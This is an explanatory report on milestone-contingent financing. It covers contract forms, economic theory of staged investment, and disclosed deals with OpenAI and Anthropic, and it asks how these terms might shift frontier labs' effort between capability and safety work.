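# How milestone-contingent financing affects frontier AI labs' choice between capability gains and safety work

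## What is milestone-contingent financing?

In milestone-contingent financing, an investor promises a company a sum of money, pays part of it upfront, and owes the rest only once the company reaches results set in the contract. Each instalment is called a tranche, and the result that releases it is called a milestone. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, have long used such terms, as have drug companies that buy rights to a smaller firm's compound. Some investors now use them with frontier labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available. A lab waiting for its next tranche has a reason to assign staff to whatever the milestone measures, which may not include finding out whether a model is dangerous.

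### Three ways of paying

Suppose a lab needs $1 billion for the next two years. Its investor could pay everything at the start or stage the money, which means paying it in instalments with a decision or a condition before each one. There are two quite different ways to stage it.

Under milestone financing, the investor might pay $400 million at signing and promise another $600 million, at a share price fixed now, if the lab's next model scores 80% on a named test within eighteen months. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, note that the investor has a contractual duty to pay once the company reaches the milestone. If the company misses it, the investor owes nothing unless the two sides agree new terms. Contracts can also provide for a near miss. In October 2025 the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, extended its model share-purchase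 contract to deals paid in tranches, with sample terms that include part payment, extensions and a window for renegotiation, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

With successive rounds, the investor pays $400 million and promises nothing further. A year later the lab tries to raise the other $600 million, from the same investor or from new ones. The price and terms of a new round have not been set in advance, which is how Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) distinguish it from the release of money already committed. No contract contains a target, but the lab knows that the next investors will look at its recent results. This dependence on recent results is implicit staging. An earlier version of the same study, Kaplan and Strömberg (2000), bases the distinction on the investor's power to end a project, which is explicit where the parties agreed the stages beforehand and implicit where the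 investor can decline to fund the next round. Implicit staging is harder for the lab to plan for, because it has to guess what will impress investors in a year's time, whether that is fast revenue growth, a high place in public rankings or a well-received launch.

The third possibility is to pay the whole $1 billion on the first day. Singapore's standard venture documents assume full payment up front, according to Singapore Law Watch, and leave the details of instalments to the parties. An investor who has paid in full can no longer stop paying after bad news, a right known as the abandonment option. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models a trade-off in which more money up front makes the project cheaper to run but enlarges the conflict of interest between founder and investor and sacrifices the value of waiting to see how the project goes.

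Real contracts often combine these arrangements. Bienz and Hirsch read the documents behind 464 financing rounds in 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004, and found staging in 70% of the cases for which they had the information. Of the staged cases, 59% used rounds alone, 17% used milestones alone and 24% used both. Milestones became more common, with the share of staged cases using them alone rising from 7% before 1998 to 24% after 2000. Bienz and Hirsch recorded a milestone only where at least a fifth of the investment depended on it, and they warn that their figure for rounds may be too high because it includes unplanned later rounds.

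Investors tied the release of money to milestones less often in the American contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg collected, which cover 213 investments in 119 companies. In almost 15% of these financings, investors held back part of their commitment until the company met some condition. The share was about 20% among first rounds of venture capital. In two cases, investors paid only 5% of their commitment at the start.

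The mixed cases matter most for AI. A lab can have a tranche outstanding under one contract and still need a new round from other investors within the year, so it has to meet a written target and an unwritten one at the same time. The terms also change meaning in recent theory. *Multilateral Contracting in Stage Financing* (Fulghieri, Hu and Varas, 2025) uses "milestone financing" for cases where a single active investor does both the screening and the monitoring, and "rounds financing" for cases where several active investors divide those jobs.

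### What a milestone can measure

Bienz and Hirsch divide milestones into financial, product and firm-specific ones. Finer categories are useful for frontier labs because types of milestones differ in how much they influence research. All the examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of milestone | What triggers the payment | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | A result that a model achieves | $600 million when a new model completes 80% of the tasks in a named programming test |
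| Revenue | Money from customers | $1 billion when sales over four quarters pass $5 billion |
| Infrastructure built | Physical plant or computing capacity in service | $2 billion when the lab's new data centre draws 500 megawatts |
| Corporate form | A legal change in what the company is | $3 billion when a lab under a charity's control becomes a company that can issue ordinary shares |
| Stock market listing | The first sale of shares to the public | $500 million on the day the shares begin trading, if the price is above $40 |
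| Safety | Evidence about harm, or a protective step | $200 million when an outside evaluator has tested the model for help with biological weapons and the lab has fixed every severe fault |

A capability milestone gives a lab a direct incentive to do capability research. A revenue milestone does so indirectly, because better models usually sell better, though a lab can also meet it by hiring salespeople. An infrastructure milestone may require no research, only land, power and chips, but the finished data centre makes larger training runs possible.

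A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must weigh. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public, describes one such form, the public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against a stated public purpose. A milestone that rewards a move into or out of this form could therefore affect safety for years, even though it doesn't measure research.

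Ordinary venture contracts contain milestones similar to most of these kinds. Kaplan and Strömberg list contracts in which investors released money when a company reached its projected net revenue, began to develop new facilities, won approval for a patent or completed clinical tests. The example in their list closest to a safety milestone involves shares instead. In one contract, employees' shares vested, giving the employees full title to them, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a new drug. The FDA is a public agency that uses its own staff and standards to decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

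A safety condition can also serve as a safety gate, which has no payment of its own. The lab must pass the gate before the investor pays a tranche, whatever else the lab has achieved. In the invented capability example above, a lab that reached 80% on the programming test would still receive nothing until it passed the gate.

Milestones can trigger changes other than payments. In one of the contracts Kaplan and Strömberg studied, investors gained voting control if operating profit fell below a threshold. In another, they gained a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. In 95% of the rounds, investors' special shares turned into ordinary shares once the company listed on the stock market on good enough terms, typically at three times or more the price the investors had paid. National Law Review's *What Entrepreneurs Need to Know About Milestone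 Financing* presents milestones mainly as a way to let a later result settle part of a disagreement over the company's value, which arises because founders think of what can go right and investors of what can go wrong.

Just over half of the conditions that Kaplan and Strömberg found, not counting share vesting, had a fixed deadline, usually 12 to 18 months after the first payment.

### What an investor can check

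Staging partly addresses moral hazard, the problem that the party receiving money can act against the payer's interest in ways the payer cannot see. The standard example is insurance. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016), a guide to the contract theory of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains that insurers make drivers bear part of the cost of an accident because a fully insured driver may become careless. The same problem arises in employment, where, as Social Science Space describes Holmström's problem, an employer who cannot watch the work can often reward only its outcome.

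Whether rewarding the outcome helps depends on what the parties can prove. A result is contractible if people can measure and check it well enough for a court or arbitrator to enforce a payment that depends on it. The investor's own knowledge is not enough, because an investor who sits on the board may be quite sure that the safety team is doing poor work but have no evidence to present in court.

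A lab's contract might contain three conditions: a score of 80% on a named test, sales of $5 billion, and a careful search for dangerous behaviour before release. The investor can have an outside firm rerun the test and auditors confirm the sales. For the search, the lab submits a report saying that its staff found nothing serious. The investor can check how many people worked on the report and for how long, but not whether they tried hard to make the model misbehave or stopped at the first reassuring answer.

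A clean safety report proves little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30% of models have a dangerous flaw, which a careful search catches 90% of the time and a careless search catches 20% of the time. A careful lab would find a flaw in 27% of its models (0.3 × 0.9) and deliver clean reports for the other 73%. A careless lab would find a flaw in only 6% (0.3 × 0.2) and deliver clean reports for the other 94%. An investor who paid for clean reports would therefore pay the careless lab more often.

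In practice, the line between what a contract can and cannot cover is less sharp than some of the theory suggests. Kaplan and Strömberg note that certain well-known models assume courts cannot verify even a company's output, yet venture investors write contracts that depend on profits, net worth and the hiring of executives. Some contracts even depend on fairly subjective results. One rewarded employees for a second version of a product with "significant new functionality", and another gave the founder share options once enough customers had bought the product and liked it. Lawyers can therefore probably write better safety milestones than the clean-report example suggests, if they find a measurable result that only a careful search produces.

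### Capability work and safety work

Capability work is meant to make models able to do more, or to do it better. It includes designing larger training runs, gathering better data and teaching a model to use software. Safety work is meant to find, prevent or limit harm from models. It includes testing models before release, researching whether a model is deceiving its users, and building filters that stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

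Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, and much work has both purposes. The clearest example is training a model to follow instructions reliably. Customers pay for this because a model that ignores half of a request is of little use to a business. It also prevents harm. For example, a model that follows instructions won't delete backups while tidying a folder if the user said to leave them alone. The two purposes don't overlap completely, though. A model that follows every instruction will also follow a criminal's, and teaching it when to refuse may reduce the lab's sales.

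What safety testers learn is also useful to the people who build products. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, for example, testers have to learn how to get its best performance at hacking, and product developers can use what they learn about getting better performance from a model.

Work that both reduces harm and helps a lab reach its next milestone is best classed as overlapping, separate from capability work and safety work proper. Counting it all as safety work would let a lab appear to double its safety effort while doing only what its revenue target already required, but leaving it out would miss real reductions in harm. Work belongs in the overlapping class if the lab would still do it even if reaching the next milestone were its only concern. A lab with a revenue milestone would clearly still do instruction training, so that counts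 as overlapping. It usually would not spend three months searching for hidden deception in a model that already sells well, so that counts as safety work proper. Milestone funding could do the most damage to safety work proper because of what economists call the multitask problem, in which effort moves away from other tasks when only one of them earns a reward.

### Four outcomes and three grades of evidence

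Milestone funding could change a lab's conduct in three ways. It could affect risk-taking, meaning the lab's willingness to bet on research that may fail badly or succeed hugely and, separately, to accept more danger to people outside the company. It could affect safety investment, meaning the staff, computing time and money that go to safety work itself. A tranche with a deadline could also clearly affect release timing, meaning when the lab tests a model and when it lets customers use it. A fourth topic, contract design, is about how the lab's conduct could shape the terms, and whether investors could write milestones that reward safety.

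Claims about these outcomes rest on three grades of evidence. The weakest, taken alone, is a theoretical prediction of what would happen if people responded to incentives as a model assumes. Bienz and Hirsch cite one such model, by Wang and Zhou, in which the threat of losing further funding makes an entrepreneur work harder. As they describe it, the model treats effort as a single quantity, so it can't predict how a lab would divide its effort between capability and safety unless someone adds a second task.

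Findings from other industries are the middle grade of evidence. They concern what real companies and investors did, but each comparison to AI labs has to be justified. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on companies more often when they spent heavily on research and when physical assets made up a smaller share of their total assets. A frontier lab fits the first description well but the second only in part, because so much of its money goes into chips and data centres. Venture rounds are also typically much smaller than a frontier lab's, with a median commitment of $4.5 million in the rounds Kaplan and Strömberg studied.

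Direct evidence about AI labs is the strongest kind and the scarcest, and much of it concerns contract terms rather than the labs' behaviour. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic's published contracts tie funding from Google to revenue targets and funding from Amazon to units of computing capacity, with the numbers blacked out. Such contracts show what the lab gets paid for. To learn whether the payment changed the lab's safety work, a researcher would have to compare that work before and after the contract, or across labs with different funding. That is difficult because there are few frontier labs, and they do not publish their safety spending on any common basis.

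## What have investors in frontier labs made their money depend on?

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made later payments depend on data centres, revenue and changes in the lab's legal or stock market status. None of the conditions the companies have published measures safety, and none clearly measures what a model can do. The condition on one large payment, in Amazon's contract with OpenAI, is secret and could be an exception. Google and Meta also train advanced models, but they fund the work largely from their own profits, so no outside investor sets milestones for it.

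The table covers deals since March 2025 in which an investor or supplier promised money or shares beyond what it handed over at the start. The SoftBank, Nvidia and AMD rows are based on those companies' announcements.

| Deal | Paid at once | Contingent sum | Trigger | Expiry | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank–OpenAI, March 2025 | $10 billion | $30 billion, of which $20 billion depended on the trigger | OpenAI completes its restructuring | 31 December 2025 | The full contract |
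| Nvidia–OpenAI, September 2025 | Nothing | Up to $100 billion | Each gigawatt of Nvidia systems in service | None announced | Final terms, which the companies never agreed |
| AMD–OpenAI, October 2025 | Nothing | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Gigawatts of AMD chips in service, AMD's share price, and technical and commercial milestones | October 2030 | Details of the milestones |
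| Microsoft and Nvidia–Anthropic, November 2025 | Not stated | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Any conditions behind "up to" |
| Amazon–OpenAI, February 2026 | $15 billion | $35 billion | A "Mandatory Funding Event", or a US stock market listing | 31 December 2028 | What the event is, and what could end the commitment |
| Google–Anthropic, April 2026 | $10 billion | $30 billion | Revenue targets | None announced | The size of the targets |
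| Amazon–Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Amazon delivers computing capacity | 30 months after Anthropic lists | The amounts of capacity |

### Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI

The Amazon–OpenAI deal comes closest to textbook milestone financing, with a fixed sum, a fixed share price and a duty to pay. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to regulators, Amazon could buy the later $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy all that remained once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed in the United States. The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full sum by the end of 2028.

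GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that under the contract Amazon would have five business days to pay after the Mandatory Funding Event. For a listing, Amazon would have until four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a confidential filing or five business days after OpenAI published its prospectus, whichever came later. Either company could ask a court to make the other honor the contract. The companies blacked out the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, the conditions on Amazon's purchases and the events that could end its obligation.

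Amazon's $35 billion commitment also depended on a separate collaboration agreement, under which Amazon gets services built on OpenAI's models. If that agreement ended, so did the commitment. OpenAI could therefore have lost the money through a commercial dispute unrelated to any milestone. Neither company has published the agreement's text.

Some journalists guessed that the secret event was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to rule this out when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." He was apparently contrasting new deals with Microsoft's contracts, which had an AGI clause. His remark doesn't quite settle the matter, because the event in Amazon's contract would have released money, not stopped a deal.

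Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July 2026. It bought $13.7 billion of the shares in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the quarter ended, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news brief on Amazon's quarterly report. The brief gives no reason for the payments, but their dates rule out some explanations.

A listing cannot have forced Amazon to buy the shares. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for one, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports, but Amazon's deadline could not arrive until OpenAI published a prospectus, and it apparently had not. The secret milestone is a possible explanation, but it doesn't fit the timing well. It would have required Amazon to buy every remaining share within five business days, whereas Amazon bought them in at least two parts, in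 different quarters. This is possible only if those five days ran across 30 June, or if Amazon had already bought some shares by choice. Most likely, Amazon paid at least the first $13.7 billion voluntarily.

If Amazon could pay early, the milestone constrained OpenAI less than the contract suggests, because Amazon could waive it. An investor has good reason to waive its own condition when it wants the lab as a customer, and OpenAI had agreed to expand its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years.

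### What the press and the filings say about Anthropic's money

Under Amazon's deal with Anthropic, Amazon's filing describes a financing facility from which Anthropic can draw up to $20 billion. None of that money was available at first, and the amount available grows as Amazon itself reaches "certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". Cape Fear Advisors read the filing the same way in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the capacity units that Rijo found in Anthropic's published contracts are consistent with that reading. Press accounts describe the terms differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing CNBC, describes $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more tied to "commercial milestones", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's sales.

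The filed version should carry more weight, since Amazon answers to regulators for its accuracy, and it changes the incentive. Anthropic cannot get the money sooner by releasing a model early or moving staff out of safety research, and it would not lose the money over a poor test result. The facility makes it easier for Anthropic to take delivery of more Amazon chips, because new money becomes available as the chips do.

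Amazon's funding of Anthropic is in effect credit from a supplier. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon provides cash as the capacity arrives, in exchange for convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) or ordinary shares, and gets much of the cash back in cloud fees.

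A quarter of Amazon's contingent money seems to have reached Anthropic without any delivery milestone. Amazon's contract let it buy up to $5 billion of shares in Anthropic's later funding rounds, which would reduce the facility by the same amount. In the second quarter, Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in the Series H round, and EconoTimes reports that this left $15 billion in the facility.

Anthropic announced that Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit "performance targets", according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo found that the contracts, which came out later, base those targets on revenue rather than Claude's performance. Anthropic could black out the figures because US rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as both confidential and not material.

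Outsiders can't tell whether the targets are demanding without knowing the numbers. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A target that looked hard in April might have been easy by September. But quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to 47%, so a target that assumed the spring's pace could now be out of reach.

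Google, too, can invest without waiting for the targets to be met. EconoTimes reports that a March 2026 agreement lets it buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares at the stock market listing price. Any such purchase reduces the amount left under a linked financing agreement, presumably the one for $30 billion.

### Payment for gigawatts

In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI put at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into service. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Spread evenly, the investment would have been up to $10 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI would have spent much of it on Nvidia's own products.

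The letter of intent never became a binding contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead joined the same funding round as Amazon with $30 billion, according to GeekWire. The change removed what would have been the industry's largest infrastructure milestone, and it shows why announced sums shouldn't be treated as money a lab can count on.

In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival, gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can use the first part once it has installed one gigawatt of AMD chips, and the last part only after it has installed six. AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, the highest of them $600. At that price the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, more than any cash tranche in the table except Nvidia's abandoned plan. OpenAI gets no money until it sells the shares, but the warrant gives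 it as direct an incentive to install chips as a cash tranche would.

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is only loosely related to milestone financing, because it sets no milestone. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on equipment, and Anthropic can never take the money as cash, according to Rijo. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The debt gives Anthropic a strong reason to earn revenue from the chips.

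In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that part of the investment arrived in the February 2026 funding round. "Up to" may mean that some of the money depended on a milestone, or only that the investors could decide the amount later.

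### SoftBank's condition on corporate form

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of an investment in OpenAI depend on the lab changing its legal structure. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and $30 billion at the end of the year. The total would drop to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by 31 December.

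At the time, a charity controlled OpenAI's business, and investors' returns were capped. The charity's directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In principle, they could hold back a profitable model because they thought it dangerous, and shareholders had little standing to object.

Making funding conditional on a new corporate structure can change that arrangement. The new structure may give other people the power to appoint and dismiss directors, or require directors to weigh shareholders' returns against the mission. It may also lift the cap on profits, which makes a gamble on enormous success more attractive to investors. The deadline adds pressure, because directors who believe a proposed structure protects the public poorly must weigh that belief against losing $20 billion on a date that everyone negotiating with them knows.

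OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and SoftBank paid the remainder in December. The change removed the cap on profits, but the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board of the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI had first proposed to end the charity's control but dropped that idea in May 2025, after SoftBank had set its condition, so the money evidently did not depend on ending that control.

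The attorneys general of Delaware and California also used the restructuring to secure safety commitments: that a committee of the Foundation could halt a model's release, and that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. It is hard to judge whether the public ended up better protected, because the old board had wider powers on paper but the new terms give public officials specific promises to enforce. Nothing published shows how much the $20 billion influenced the outcome, because OpenAI had other reasons to want a structure familiar to investors.

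Anthropic's structure limits how much control its corporate backers can buy. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Strategic partners mainly hold shares without votes, so if Anthropic meets Google's revenue targets, it should give up some ownership but little control.

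In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) is less reassured by this structure, arguing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust and that its trustees seem better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. On that view, the main risk to safety governance at Anthropic comes from inside the company and involves no investor's milestone.

### How many triggers measure what

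Three of the triggers in the table concern infrastructure: those in Nvidia's abandoned plan, AMD's warrant and Amazon's facility for Anthropic. Two are corporate events at OpenAI, its restructuring and its listing. Google's is the only trigger known to depend on revenue. AMD's warrant also depends on AMD's share price, which OpenAI can influence only indirectly.

None of these deals clearly makes funding depend on capability, though two are uncertain. The Mandatory Funding Event could be a test score, a revenue figure or something else. AMD's warrant includes "technical" milestones, but AMD described these as steps OpenAI needs to take to use AMD's chips at scale, which has more to do with data-centre engineering than with what models can do.

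None of the disclosed conditions concerns safety either. The blacked-out passages, such as those on the events that could have ended Amazon's commitment to OpenAI, probably don't contain a safety condition, because labs and investors like to advertise their concern for safety and revealing that a payment depended on it would give away few commercial secrets.

So none of these deals is confirmed to tie an investor's money directly to a more capable model, which is the simplest worry about milestone funding. Their revenue and infrastructure triggers reward capability work only indirectly. That incentive can still be strong, but it leaves the lab more choice about how to respond.

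### Does the contingent money still bind?

A conditional payment can change a lab's behaviour only if the lab needs the money, would have trouble finding it elsewhere, and has some influence over whether the condition is met. Anthropic has little influence over the condition on Amazon's facility, because Amazon controls the delivery of the chips. Google's $30 billion is therefore the main cash tranche where Anthropic's own actions can still affect whether it receives the money.

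Anthropic does not look short of cash. When it applied to list, it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. In mid-November it expected to raise $56 billion to $63 billion by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The listing raised $81.3 billion. Together with the earlier cash, that is roughly $210 billion, before subtracting fees, the share of the proceeds that went to existing shareholders, and whatever Anthropic spent in the autumn.

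By comparison, Google and Amazon together had at most $45 billion of contingent money left to provide, and less if Google used its option at the listing. The listing also triggered a time limit on Amazon's facility, which now expires around May 2029.

The money wouldn't be hard to replace, either. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). At that price, Anthropic could raise $30 billion by selling about 3% of itself to other investors.

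Meeting the target might even be a bad deal for Anthropic's other shareholders. Google invested its first $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. If it invested the next $30 billion at the same valuation, that money would buy nearly 8% of the company. This is only a possibility, because Anthropic redacted several of the conversion prices in its contracts, but a fast-growing lab has little reason to hurry to meet a target if the investment it unlocks is priced at an old, low valuation.

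Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. The contingent money would cover about 5% of that. Spread evenly over twenty years, the commitments would cost about $45 billion a year, though the real schedule is unlikely to be even. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

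Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion of the total to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so late delivery postpones payment but weak demand for Claude does not. Once a data centre is ready, Anthropic has to pay for it even if it holds back the model that was going to run there.

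Some large commitments are easier to cancel. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a contract that Augment values at more than $40 billion. Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, which leaves Anthropic firmly committed to less than $4 billion. The $895.4 billion probably overstates what Anthropic would have to pay in a crisis, although nothing published shows by how much.

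Even allowing generously for that, the commitments create a far greater need for revenue than Google's targets could. If Google dropped its condition, Anthropic would still have to sell enough to pay for its chips. Mowshowitz finds a similar pressure towards capability, which no investor wrote down as a milestone, in the listing documents. Anthropic argues there that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research.

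OpenAI is in a weaker position. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarised by Cape Fear Advisors. At that rate of loss, Amazon's $50 billion would last a little over two years, though OpenAI's revenue and spending have changed since. SoftBank's 2025 money and Amazon's have both been paid, so OpenAI has no large cash tranche left to earn from the deals in the table. AMD's warrant remains in place on its original terms.

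Amazon's early payment also removed one financial incentive for OpenAI to go public. Until July 2026, a listing would have required Amazon to invest the rest of the money it had committed. After July, a listing would not have triggered any further payment. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026, and gave the work that safety and alignment would require as one reason. By then, waiting to list did not delay any payment from Amazon. Even before July, waiting would not have forfeited the money, because Amazon's commitment ran to the end of 2028.

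Safety may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI said in June that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in September the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it expected. By December it was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027.

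OpenAI now depends on implicit staging. Because its losses are so large, that dependence probably matters more than any of the written triggers did.

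## Why do investors pay in stages, and does staging work as theory says?

An investor who pays in stages can stop after bad news. Suppose an investor owns all of a project that costs $40 million now and another $60 million in a year. Before the second payment, the investor will get news that is equally likely to be good or bad. The project will pay back an average of $160 million after good news, but only $40 million after bad news.

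If the investor pays the full $100 million on the first day, it gets back $160 million half the time and $40 million the other half, so on average it gains nothing. If it pays $40 million first, it can wait for news before paying the other $60 million. After bad news, that $60 million would bring back only $40 million, so the investor stops and loses only the $40 million it has already spent.

| | After good news | After bad news | Average |
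|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 million at once | Gain of $60 million | Loss of $60 million | 0 |
| Pay $40 million, then decide | Gain of $60 million | Loss of $40 million | Gain of $10 million |

The abandonment option is worth $10 million here because it saves $20 million half the time. It would be worth $20 million if the investor heard the same news earlier, after spending only $20 million and with $80 million still to pay. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes milestones as a cheaper way to learn how good a project is, and gives building a prototype as a typical example. The option is worth less if the founder can make bad news look good through window dressing. A founder who disguised bad news half the time would cut the option's value to $5 million.

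An investor can get the option to stop funding from a milestone contract, or by being free to decline the next round. *Venture Capital Finance* (Repullo and Suarez, 2003) shows that the best contract depends on whether outsiders can verify the conditions for continuing. If they can, the investor and the company can agree in advance when funding will continue, and the investor takes a constant share of the proceeds. If they can't, the two sides sign a contract for the start-up phase and renegotiate it later.

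Renegotiation can also give a founder less reason to work hard in the first stage. After good news in the example, another $60 million will produce $160 million, which leaves $100 million to divide. An investor with no competitors could demand most of that. If the founder expects such a demand, the harm from reduced effort can outweigh the value of being able to stop. Tennert, Lambert and Burghof (2018), in *Moral Hazard in High-Risk Environments*, find a related trade-off in theory and in data. Investors who hold money back learn more about a risky company before they commit, but they give up the benefits of committing more money.

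### A founder who can threaten to leave

The option to abandon a project matters only if bad news is possible. Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, gives a reason to stage investment even in a project everyone expects to succeed. A founder can't bind herself to keep her side of the deal after the investor's money is spent.

Suppose a founder needs $100 million to build something worth $160 million, and promises the investor $120 million of the proceeds. The investor pays the full amount on the first day and the company spends it. The founder then threatens to leave unless the investor accepts $50 million instead. Without her, the unfinished product would sell for only $30 million, so the investor does better by agreeing. An investor who expects this won't fund the project, and it never starts, even though it would have been worth $60 million more than it cost.

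Staging weakens the founder's threat to leave. The investor pays, say, $20 million and waits until the founder's work has produced something another team could use, such as a prototype or working code. This is collateral, because the investor could sell it or build on it if the founder left. The investor then pays the next instalment, and each instalment adds to the collateral. If the investor has paid $60 million by the time the collateral is worth $50 million, it can lose only $10 million if the founder leaves.

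The argument assumes that the founder is hard to replace, that the work produces something useful as it goes along, and that the investor can take possession of it as collateral. Smirnov and Wait (2007), in *Staged Financing with a Variable Return*, allow the collateral to grow at any pace and find that some profitable projects may still go unfunded, even if the founder has money of her own or neither side minds waiting.

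### A founder who gains by taking longer

Staging can also give a founder who expects another payment next month less reason to succeed this month. Ulrich Hege and Dirk Bergemann built a series of models of this problem. In them, nobody knows at the start whether the project can succeed or how long it will take. Money speeds up the work, but the founder controls the money and can divert it for her own use.

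A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this shortens funding. A project costs $10 million a month and has a 50% chance of being able to work. If it can work, each month's spending has a 20% chance of producing a breakthrough worth $300 million. Without a breakthrough, the chance that the project can work falls to 44% after one month, 34% after three and 17% after seven. Someone spending their own money should keep going for up to eight months, because until then each month's expected gain (the chance that the project can work × 0.2 × $300 million) is above $10 million.

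An outside investor has to stop sooner because the founder could divert each month's $10 million. To prevent this, the contract has to offer her an expected reward of at least $10 million for using the money properly. Each month therefore costs the investor at least $20 million in funding and expected reward. The expected gain from another month drops below $20 million after four months, so the investor stops then at the latest, and the other four worthwhile months of search never happen.

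The founder also gains from delay, which makes the problem worse. The monthly payments end once she succeeds, but if she diverts the money and blames bad luck, she gets another payment next month and still has her chance of a breakthrough. The more months of funding she can count on, the larger the reward she needs for succeeding now. An investor can keep that reward affordable by cutting off the funding early.

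Hege and Bergemann (1998), in *Venture capital financing, moral hazard, and learning*, find that the founder's share under the best contract changes over time, and that the cost of keeping her honest may still stop the project too soon. Closer involvement by the investor, including occasionally replacing the managers, reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, compare an investor who can see how the founder uses the money with one who can't, and find that funding stops too early in both cases. One reason is that an investor who has watched a founder waste a month's money may still think the project worth another month, which makes the threat to stop hard to believe. Funding slows over time when the investor can see how the money is used, and speeds up when the investor can't.

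### Deadlines when only the founder can see progress

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a project that everyone knows is good. An investor who could trust the founder would fund it until it succeeded, so any deadline in the model exists only to control moral hazard.

They begin with a project that needs one breakthrough. The investor's best deadline is

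T = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − c)/φ]

where λ is the monthly rate of breakthroughs while the founder works, Π is what a breakthrough is worth, c is the monthly cost, and φ is what the founder would gain from diverting a month's money. Put in the numbers from the previous example, but suppose that the project is certain to be workable. Then λ is 0.2, Π is $300 million, and c and φ are both $10 million. The deadline comes out at about eight months, by which time the project has an 80% chance of having succeeded. So the investor knowingly gives up on one good project in five.

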